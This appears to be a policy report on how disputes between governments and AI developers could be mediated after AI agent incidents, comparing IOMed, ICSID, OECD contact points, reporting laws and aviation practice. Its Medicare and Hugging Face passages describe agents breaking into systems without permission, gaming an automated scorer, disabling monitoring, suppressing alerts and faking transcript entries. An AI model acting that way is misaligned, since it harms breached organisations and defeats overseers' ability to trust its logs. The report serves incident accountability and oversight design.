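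In late November 2026, IOMed's *Basic Documents* listed 47 signatories and 19 contracting states, the ones that have formally joined. The contracting states include China, Pakistan, Kenya, Serbia, Cuba and Sierra Leone, which is the only one that joined without signing first. Indonesia and Nigeria have signed, while the United States and Australia have not.

Contracting states may exclude types of dispute in advance, and several have made broad exclusions. Venezuela excludes disputes about its vital interests, and Myanmar excludes anything it considers inappropriate for mediation. Cuba excludes commercial or investment disputes between a state and a foreign national, the category that a case between a government and a foreign AI developer would have to fall into.

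IOMed announced its first success in *Global Mediation Summit Held in Hong Kong* (2026), which reports that a mediation in early May resolved a maritime dispute. The Standard's *HK mediation body sets sights on space economy after settling first maritime* (2026) adds that the dispute concerned a chain of contracts for hiring a ship and involved a company from China and one from Singapore, which has not joined IOMed. Cheng gave these details of the dispute with the parties' consent and withheld the rest.

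IOMed had resolved at least one more dispute by July, according to *Hong Kong-based mediation body adds at least 1 more successful case to tally* (Lin, 2026). In November Cheng mentioned successes in disputes involving Malaysia and Singapore, again including one over a shipping contract. No government is known to have been a party to any of these cases, so they give little idea of how IOMed would handle a dispute between a ministry and a technology company that distrust each other.

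Lawyers have raised two further concerns. Wolters Kluwer's *The IOMed Convention* notes that the convention has no rule for enforcing settlements between states. Doughty Street Chambers' *International Organisation for Mediation (IOMed)* argues that the organisation's independence remains to be proved and will depend partly on how it handles its first prominent cases. Cheng told a radio programme that parties with geopolitical worries come to accept the organisation's work once she has explained it. She also said that it was studying new fields such as commodity markets and the space economy, but did not mention AI.

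### Investment mediation

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body best known for arbitration between foreign investors and governments, introduced separate mediation rules in 2022. *Chapter I* of those rules allows a mediation that relates to an investment, involves a state and has the parties' written consent. A government agency can be a party if its state approves. Unlike IOMed's convention, these conditions do not require the company to come from another country.

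ICSID's *Chapter II* explains how to start a case. If the parties have agreed in writing to mediate, either can file a request at once. If they have not, one side can ask ICSID to pass on an offer to mediate, and the other has 60 days to accept. ICSID does nothing more if the other side refuses or fails to answer. The request must describe the investment, and the secretary-general registers the case if it appears to meet the conditions.

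ICSID's *Chapter IV* requires the mediator to be impartial and independent of the parties. The parties choose the mediator together and can require particular expertise, so a ministry and a developer could ask for someone who can read security logs. Documents and information from the mediation are confidential unless the parties agree otherwise, the information is available elsewhere or the law requires disclosure.

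Governments have made little use of such procedures. ICSID had registered about 1,000 cases by 2024, and almost all of them were arbitrations. A common explanation is that an official who agrees to pay a company can be accused of wasting public money or even of corruption, but an official who loses an arbitration can blame the arbitrators. A minister who settled quietly with an AI developer would run a similar risk.

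### Enforcing a settlement under the Singapore Convention

The Singapore Convention on Mediation is a UN treaty, in force since 2020, that lets a party to a mediated settlement ask the courts of a member state to enforce it directly, without first winning a lawsuit for breach of contract. The treaty does not provide mediators. Singapore Mediation Centre's *The Singapore Mediation Convention* explains that the treaty uses the usual definition of mediation, which does not limit who may mediate. A settlement reached through ICSID, IOMed or a private mediator could therefore qualify.

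However, the treaty applies only to international commercial disputes. It also had only 18 parties as of July 2025, despite 58 signatories, by Conflict of Laws' count. The United States and Australia had signed but not ratified it.

A state that joins the convention can also declare under Article 8 that it will not apply the convention to settlements to which the state or any of its agencies is a party. Belarus and Saudi Arabia have made this reservation.

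Suppose a developer promises to warn a ministry within 48 hours of any future break-in, and the ministry promises to keep the developer's technical records secret. If the ministry's state has made the reservation, the developer cannot use the convention in that state's courts to protect the records. The ministry might still be able to enforce the 48-hour promise in the developer's home state, if that state has ratified the convention without a reservation that prevents this. The developer would probably notice this imbalance before signing.

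A court may refuse to enforce unclear obligations, so a promise to give notice within 48 hours would be much safer than one to give notice "promptly".

### The High Commissioner on National Minorities

The OSCE has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and every member of the European Union. It created the post of High Commissioner on National Minorities in 1992, while Yugoslavia was breaking up in war. The commissioner looks for tensions over minorities that could lead to conflict and tries to calm them early.

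The 1992 mandate requires the commissioner to work in confidence and independently of the parties. The commissioner can take up a situation without a government's invitation, and can gather information from newspapers and private organisations as well as from officials. But the mandate excludes complaints about the treatment of individuals, and the commissioner may not deal with anyone who practises or publicly condones terrorism.

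Max van der Stoel, a former Dutch foreign minister, was the first to hold the post. In 1993 Estonia's parliament passed a law on foreigners that alarmed the country's many Russian speakers. Leaders in Narva and Sillamäe, two mostly Russian-speaking towns, called referendums on autonomy. Van der Stoel travelled between the towns and the capital. The government promised him not to use force to stop the votes, and the local leaders promised to accept a court's ruling on whether they were legal. The president had meanwhile sent the law back to parliament, which softened it. The towns held their referendums, the court ruled them illegal, and there was no violence.

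Van der Stoel's visits were public, but he kept his conversations private and put his advice in letters to foreign ministers. The OSCE usually published the letters later with the governments' replies. He could not reward or punish anyone, so he relied on persuasion and on the support of other states.

If persuasion is not enough, the commissioner can issue a formal early warning to the participating states, though commissioners have seldom done so. Van der Stoel issued one in May 1999, when refugees from Kosovo were putting Macedonia under great strain. Knut Vollebaek issued another in June 2010, days after ethnic violence broke out in southern Kyrgyzstan, which was too late to prevent a conflict that killed more than 400 people. But a commissioner who warns too soon may lose the trust of the government concerned.

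The office's successes are hard to prove, because nobody knows which tensions would have led to violence without it. The office also depends on consensus among the OSCE's members. In 2020 they could not agree on appointments, and the post stayed vacant for more than four months.

### Testing the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government portal without permission, and OpenAI knew for 29 days before it told the government. The table applies each mandate to these facts.

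| Procedure | Does it cover the dispute? | Must the United States consent? | Could it start within days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Contact Point | Probably, if a ministry may complain | No, though the US office might lead | No |
| IOMed, between Australia and OpenAI | Only if the dispute is commercial or concerns an investment | No | Possibly, if both sides agree and the council's conditions allow it |
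| IOMed, between Australia and the United States | Yes | Yes, as a party | Possibly, on the same terms |
| ICSID mediation | Only if it relates to an investment | No | Yes, if both sides agree at once |
| High Commissioner on National Minorities | No | No | The office can act that fast, but has no mandate here |

A contact point would start with the six criteria in the UK NCP's *Initial assessment* of an unrelated case about a bank. These are the complainant's identity and interest, whether the issue is material and substantiated, whether the guidelines cover the company, whether the company's activities are linked to the issue, the effect of other laws and proceedings, and whether an examination would serve the guidelines' purpose.

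Services Australia would have an obvious interest. OpenAI had admitted what its agent did, which would supply the evidence and establish the link to the company. The guidelines cover OpenAI because it operates from the United States, an adhering country. No criminal investigation had begun, and a parliamentary inquiry would not necessarily prevent mediation. The complaint would probably pass, most plausibly as one about poor due diligence and late disclosure.

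Speed would be the main difficulty. If Australia had complained on 10 September 2026, the day it received OpenAI's email, the contact points could have taken until about February 2027 to begin mediation under the recommended timetable. A case of average length would end in February 2029.

It is also uncertain which office would lead. The OECD says the contact point of the country where the problem arose generally leads. Yet in 2025 the office in the company's headquarters country led 10 of the 15 closed cases in which the company and the problem were in different adhering countries. Offices can also transfer cases. In March 2026, Australia's office, AusNCP, announced that it had passed a complaint to its Chilean counterpart.

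The US contact point is part of the State Department. The disclaimer on AusNCP's *Final Statement* (2026) in another case shows that the Australian Treasury publishes the Australian contact point's decisions. The mediation would therefore take place under the authority of either the victim's government or the developer's. Australia uses independent examiners, and the OECD keeps a list of professional mediators for contact points, but only four contact points consisted entirely of outside experts in 2024.

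At IOMed and ICSID, the obstacle is the type of dispute. Lawyers often define "commercial" broadly enough to include relationships without a contract, but the relationship must still be commercial in nature. OpenAI was not selling to Services Australia or buying from it when the agent got into the portal during an internal test. If Services Australia had been using OpenAI's products and the agent had misused that access, the dispute would be much easier to call commercial.

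The investment argument is weaker still. AI companies hope to build data centres in Australia, but the break-in had nothing to do with a data centre. Since both sides would have to consent to mediation, they might agree to describe the dispute as related to an investment. The ICSID secretary-general would judge only whether the request appeared to meet the conditions. But a court might not accept that description if one side later tried to enforce the settlement under the Singapore Convention.

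Disputes over blocked products fit IOMed's rules better. When Indonesia blocked Grok, it stopped a foreign company from serving customers there, so IOMed could probably have treated the dispute as commercial, subject to its council's conditions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also commercial, since it began with a contract, but IOMed could not have taken it as a dispute between a state and a foreign company because Anthropic is American. ICSID's rules would not exclude Anthropic for being American, though the company would have had to show that the dispute related to an investment.

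None of the procedures between a government and a company formally requires the consent of the company's home state. But when states submit a dispute that involves a third state, IOMed requires that third state's consent. For example, if Australia and Britain disagreed about how to share records that the United States controlled, they would need American consent to take the dispute to IOMed.

Australia and the United States could use IOMed's broadest class of disputes, which covers nearly any disagreement between states. They would not have to call the break-in commercial, but OpenAI would not be a party. Under any procedure, the United States could still forbid OpenAI to release its records.

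ICSID could start quickly only if both sides wanted it to. If Australia had offered mediation on 24 September, the day the prime minister announced the breach, OpenAI could have waited until 23 November to reply. By then the government had published its review and promised a regulator.

### What would have to change

National Contact Points would need the least legal change. The guidelines are recommendations, so governments could revise them without a new treaty, as they did in 2023. Governments would have to confirm that a public body may complain about a company. They would also need to add a faster procedure for incidents, in which coordination and initial assessment take days, and a rule that an outsider mediates whenever the lead office belongs to the affected state or the home state.

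Each contact point writes its own case-handling procedures, and 17 changed theirs in 2025, so Australia could introduce much of this at home. An office can work faster than the recommended times, but it would need more staff, and developers would have to agree to answer at short notice.

IOMed's governing council could set conditions for non-members such as Australia to bring cases. The convention would probably need to be amended before IOMed could take disputes between states and foreign companies that fall outside commerce and investment. IOMed would also need mediators or advisers who understand AI systems.

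ICSID's member states could vote to drop the words "relate to an investment" from the mediation rules. But under its founding treaty, ICSID's purpose is to help resolve investment disputes, and an amendment to that treaty takes effect only when every member has ratified it. ICSID has more than 150 members, and they are unlikely to all ratify an amendment for the sake of AI incidents.

For both IOMed and ICSID, a contract would be more practical. A government that buys AI services or approves a data centre could require the developer to report any unauthorised access to government systems within 48 hours and to mediate disputes about such incidents. A late report would then breach a commercial or investment agreement, and either side could start mediation without waiting for new consent. IOMed already publishes a model clause for this purpose. This would not help a government that has no contract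 with the developer whose agent breaks into its systems.

The Singapore Convention would be more useful if the United States and Australia ratified it without the reservation for government settlements. It still would not cover a break-in with no commercial connection unless its members agreed to extend the treaty to such disputes.

The High Commissioner would need a new mandate that covers AI incidents and gives companies a place in the talks. All 57 OSCE states, including Russia and the United States, would have to approve it. Australia would have no vote because it is only an OSCE partner, and China is neither a member nor a partner.

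## Can talks stay confidential when others need to know about the incident?

National Contact Points, IOMed and ICSID all keep at least part of a mediation confidential. Confidentiality suits a dispute over a shipping contract, because outsiders seldom need the details urgently. But after an AI incident, other organisations may be vulnerable to the same attack, regulators may have a legal right to a report, and citizens may want to know what their government accepted in return for settling.

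### What confidentiality protects

A developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to say as little as possible. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also used OpenAI's own disclosure against it, citing its early October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other developers might conclude that publishing less is safer.

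Employees have their own reasons to keep quiet. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Engineers might tell a mediator more in private, but only if their employer promised not to ask who had said what.

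Confidentiality also protects security details. If a ministry has not yet repaired a flaw in its server, publicly describing how the agent got in could help other attackers. Keeping talks private also makes it easier for both sides to concede. A developer can offer to pay for repairs without appearing to admit guilt, and a minister who has condemned the company on television can consider modest terms before having to defend them.

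Neither of the first two arguments requires much secrecy. A government can protect candid developers by promising not to use their reports as evidence, and security details become far less dangerous once someone has fixed the flaw. The argument about concessions is harder to answer, because negotiators who must explain every draft to the press will avoid offers they might have to withdraw.

### What secrecy costs other people

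The same agent, or another running on the same model, may have used the same method elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier evidence of trouble. On 26 June, agents found a way to take full control of an internal store of software packages, where they were already leaving each other messages. The attack on Hugging Face began about two weeks later. OpenAI's staff might not have guessed which company was at risk, but a general warning would have given others a reason to check their systems.

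Secrecy also prevents the public from judging a settlement. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example, whose server an agent had broken into, promises not to tell parliament or the police in return for $3 million for repairs and two years of free software. The developer avoids publicity and the minister avoids questions about the server, but people whose records were on it may never find out. A mediator who counts any signed agreement as a success has little reason to object.

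Defenders of quiet talks can reply that a developer that expects a public rebuke might hide an incident nobody else has noticed. This argument is persuasive where reporting is voluntary, but less so where the law requires a report and punishes concealment, because the developer then risks more by hiding the incident.

### Reports that a mediator cannot waive

Several laws now require such reports from the largest developers, or soon will.

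| Rule | Start | Who receives the report | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, which spells out that duty for companies that sign it | Published July 2025 | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
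| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk AI systems | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days in general, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest cases |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
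| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours |

Two of these start dates have changed. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect. New York amended the RAISE Act after passing it, and Mondaq gives 1 January 2027 as the final start date.

A mediator cannot waive any of these duties, because the developer owes them to a regulator who is not a party to the talks. The duty in Article 55 applies even to companies that have not signed the voluntary code of practice. Any agreement to mediate would therefore need to exempt legally required reports from confidentiality, as ICSID's rules already do.

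Incident reports are also due well before a mediation is likely to end. The longest limit for a first report is 15 days, while a party that receives an offer of mediation through ICSID has 60 days to reply. A National Contact Point can spend five months on preliminaries and another six on the talks. Under the EU code, a developer should also send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A developer in mediation would therefore be reporting to the AI Office throughout the talks.

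However, these laws leave large gaps. California's law mainly covers incidents that injure someone or involve a catastrophic risk, including some in which a model deceives its developer. LawAI doubted that state law required even the Hugging Face attack to be reported. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation its agent has broken into. A regulator may also keep a report from the public, and California exempts these reports from its public records law.

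The Medicare breach caused no known injury and affected an Australian system, so probably none of these rules applied to it. But OpenAI was slow by their standards. Its security staff had documented the breach by 12 August. Counted from then, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, a five-day limit on 17 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. Australia's planned reporting duty could close this gap if it sets a comparable deadline and requires notice to the victim.

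### What outsiders could check after the Hugging Face breach

A deadline can make a developer report an incident, but meeting it doesn't prove that the report is accurate. Everyone else depends on the logs the developer chooses to hand over. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best available test of how much outsiders can find out.

OpenAI had started the agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Many of the tasks could not be solved in the permitted way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, found each other through the package store and began to cooperate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, and about 700 took part in the attack.

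This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how people could lose control of AI. OpenAI invited them in for two days and later extended this to six. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models for the analysis.

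OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and some 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search the company's infrastructure themselves or run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved. They left out the following:

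- how far the agents had compromised security;
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

A ministry whose server an agent had entered would want answers to these questions. The investigation's formal scope was also limited to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It excluded the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

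The choice of data also mattered. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity in the period. A ministry could likewise pick random entries from its server's log and ask the developer for the matching agent records.

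Such a comparison would also guard against false records. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out better ones. An honest developer could therefore hand over complete logs that are still partly wrong. The victim's server holds a second record that the agent may not have been able to alter.

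The length of the transcripts was another problem. Many ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that took some time to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied. As in the earlier numerical example, an expert's finding helps only if it is accurate enough for the state to act on it.

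OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to state whether the cuts affected their conclusions, and wrote that no important cuts had gone unmentioned. Similarly, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed what the company had removed for publication. A mediator could have an expert acceptable to both sides read everything and tell the ministry only whether the missing passages affect the dispute.

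The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to have more access, including permission to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. But narrower first inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner. In a dispute with a state, this suggests a quick inquiry into what the agent did on the server, followed by a slower one into why.

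### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigator who already knew the company's systems could start sooner. On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. People in the industry call them embedded evaluators. The evaluators' terms differ greatly between the two companies.

Six METR employees have had desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they generally cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models. They can publish their views on incidents without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that it considers the cuts excessive.

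On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, tests models for deceptive behaviour and will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can make the refusal public.

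The others have narrower tasks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce, a research lab, reviews OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

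Critics argue that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-level" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which staff they meet. In an NPR story reposted as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

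The other dispute is about money. Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting company, and will pay it directly for its work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that same day saying evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, the adviser who took part in the public argument over Fable 5, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

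An affected state would have a more basic objection to embedded evaluators, because it did not choose them. Their agreements are with the developer and give foreign governments no right to ask questions. The evaluators could still be useful on the first day by making sure that nobody deletes the relevant records and by answering a short list of questions from the ministry, whose own expert could check the answers later.

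Tests would be of limited use for confirming that a promised repair will last. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. A settlement should therefore require prompt notice of any new break-in, even if the repaired model has passed every test.

### How aviation separates learning from blame

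The investigators' report also appeared on the LessWrong forum, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. A reader there asked for the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Aviation has had decades to work out how to learn from people who may also be at fault.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives accident investigations the sole objective of preventing accidents, not assigning blame or liability. The state where the crash happened leads the inquiry, and the states that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each appoint a representative. Investigators are supposed to send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. If an AI investigation followed this model, the affected state would lead,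 the developer's home state would have a representative, and the developer would supply technical advisers.

US law separates facts from blame in a similar way. In a lawsuit for damages, lawyers can generally use the investigators' factual findings, but not the Board's report and its conclusions on probable cause. Passengers' families still sue airlines and manufacturers, and regulators still impose penalties.

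Pilots and others can report smaller errors in confidence to a system that NASA, the US space agency, has run since the 1970s. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, agrees not to use the reports to punish people and usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. It matters that NASA receives the reports, because it cannot take away pilots' licences.

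Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine industries. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and they suggest separate systems for the two purposes. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an office that may fine it for them. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that health care's reliance on voluntary reports had left incidents unrecorded, and it recommends combining them with mandatory reports and reports from the public.

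The comparison with aviation is limited because an airline can hardly hide a crash, whereas an AI agent's break-in can go unnoticed for weeks. Air investigators can also take control of the wreckage and flight recorders, but no state has given investigators equivalent powers over a foreign developer's logs.

### How security researchers time their disclosures

People who find software flaws have a different solution, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for these flaws, normally gives makers 90 days, and usually waits another 30 after a timely repair so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. Because the deadline is known in advance, the maker cannot extend the secrecy by negotiating slowly.

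OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that the company finds in other organisations' software. It sets no strict timetable for publication, but allows OpenAI to publish with the maker's permission or when there is credible evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw. OpenAI may also inform public response teams, which pass on security warnings, without the maker's consent.

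This practice may help explain why OpenAI sent its notice about Medicare to a mailbox for reporting security flaws. But the notice concerned a break-in as well as a flaw. Someone who finds a flaw usually has nothing to hide from the software's maker, while a developer whose agent has exploited one is also the intruder and may want to delay publication to protect itself. So neither the developer nor the victim should control the timetable alone.

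### Releasing the facts and negotiating the remedy

An AI incident process could separate the inquiry into facts from the argument about blame, as in aviation. It could also give different people the facts at different times, with a deadline for publication, as in coordinated disclosure. Under a process that combines the two, urgent facts would go out at once and the parties would negotiate only the remedy in private. The time limits below are illustrative, except those set by law.

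| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which system the agent entered, how, what it copied and whether it is still active | The victim and its national cyber agency | Within 24 hours of discovery, even if incomplete |
| Reports that the law requires | Regulators | By the legal deadline |
| Signs of the same attack, without the victim's name | Public response teams and others at risk | Within days |
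| A short account of the incident | The public | After the repair, and no later than 14 days after the first notice |
| Offers and drafts on payment, repairs and future notice | The parties and the mediator | Private during the talks |
| The final terms and the investigators' findings | The public, with any cuts checked by an outside expert | When the talks end |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have told the Australian government by 13 August and the public would have known by 27 August, four weeks before the prime minister's announcement. The two sides could then have negotiated a fixed notice period while officials repaired the portal, and keeping their drafts secret for a few weeks would have put nobody at risk.

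The process is weakest when the facts a developer reports also determine how much it owes. If the first notice shows that the agent copied patient records, the ministry can demand much more money, so a worried developer might send a vague notice on time and save the details for the talks. The ministry could promise not to use the notice as evidence, but that promise would not bind other governments, so California's attorney general, for instance, could still sue.

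Early information can also be wrong. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach substantially revised their report after each return visit. The Australian government's first account understated the agent's visits to other websites. A 24-hour notice should therefore state what the developer has not yet checked, and the developer should have to correct any errors in it.

Some questions are about both what happened and who is to blame. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. Knowing whether staff saw those signs could help other companies prevent an attack, but it could also decide the lawsuit. Investigators might need to interview engineers confidentially and publish the lessons later without names. Some of the findings would then be delayed, and OpenAI is small enough that colleagues might still guess who had spoken.

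Someone also has to decide what is urgent. The developer and the ministry may both prefer to call an embarrassing fact harmless. If the mediator could overrule them and publish, neither side would speak freely. A national response team or regulator would be better placed to decide, provided it was not responsible for the breached system. The developer's home state might still forbid the release of technical details. The victim could then publish only what its own server had recorded.

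A developer could still use the private talks to buy a state's silence. The agreement to mediate should therefore rule out any promise to withhold information from police, regulators, legislators or other victims. The parties might still reach an unwritten understanding, but publishing the final payment would make it harder to hide. Journalists and legislators could then ask why a developer had paid $3 million for a repair that cost $200,000.

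## How do political disagreements about AI affect mediation?

Even if the ministry and the developer have agreed on who learns what, and when, their talks could still go wrong because other people want to use the incident in a larger argument about AI. Such arguments can enter the talks through the choice of forum, the wording of the mediator's mandate, links to other disputes, and the aims of the mediator's sponsor.

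Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Anyone who believes this has a reason to treat a serious incident as an opportunity. On 23 September 2026 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council what he had learned from the attack on his company. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, and called open-source models important tools. His request for standards follows directly from the attack. His claim about open-source models may also be right, but it suits a company whose platform hosts them.

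### What governments wanted in autumn 2026

The United States opposes international control of AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control". Trump had said much the same in the General Assembly the day before. Kratsios wants each country to legislate for its own people, and Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* records him taking the same position in India in February. The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI* quotes a more competitive reason that Trump gave after meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that week: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

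China wants a framework based on consensus, with the UN at its centre. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also objected to "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides. The Irish Times reads this as criticism of Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for AI and computer chips less dependent on China. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that a US official had presented a declaration at a Pax Silica summit in June, urging governments to see AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict.

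Many other governments want international oversight. More than 20 leaders have endorsed a Norwegian and Finnish call for controls on the most capable models. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested considering a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change. France also wants an international framework, and Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

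Switzerland prefers minimal AI rules. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, said in July that the UN should present a "minimal" form of governance and that the industry should certify companies with good practices, according to Swissinfo's *Bundesrat Rösti fordert minimale globale KI-Regeln*. But members of parliament from all parliamentary groups want the June 2027 summit in Geneva to focus on AI's global risks, Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*.

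These positions concern rules for AI, and a government can hold any of them while accepting a mediator in a particular case. In July 2025 the Security Council, of which the United States is a permanent member, unanimously adopted a resolution urging states to use the methods in Article 33 of the UN Charter. The resolution also called on states to support the Secretary-General's mediation (United Nations, *Adopting Resolution 2788 (2025), Security Council Seeks to Bolster UN Toolkit*, 2025).

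### Choosing a forum

Kratsios warned that international dialogue "in this forum and in others" must not drift towards global governance, though he did not object to talks as such. Mediation could drift in this way. If a UN mediator settled ten break-ins and each settlement required notice within 48 hours, the eleventh developer would hear that 48 hours was the normal term. American officials might then see this as a global rule that no legislature had passed, and countries that want such a rule might welcome it.

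The United States might therefore refuse a UN forum even for a dispute it wanted to settle. China, in turn, might object to a mediator from a country in the US-led Pax Silica group. If an AI agent from a Chinese developer broke into an American ally's servers and the ally proposed such a mediator, Beijing could call the arrangement another exclusive "small circle" of countries.

The UN Secretary-General would be an obvious candidate to mediate, but António Guterres has long pushed for global governance of AI. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* describes this as putting him at odds with Trump. Even if he handled a case fairly, an American developer's lawyers could cite his speeches as evidence of bias. His successor, who takes office in January 2027, could avoid this problem by saying less about regulation, but many member states would object.

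The parties can avoid some of these political disagreements by choosing a person instead of an institution as mediator. A retired judge whom both sides trust has no seat at the UN and no members to satisfy. But the parties then lose the ready-made rules of an existing institution.

### "Super intelligence" or AI?

Trump told the General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and that the US government should say "superintelligence" instead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after Xi's visit, the White House said the two countries had agreed to use the new term. The White House named their planned talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

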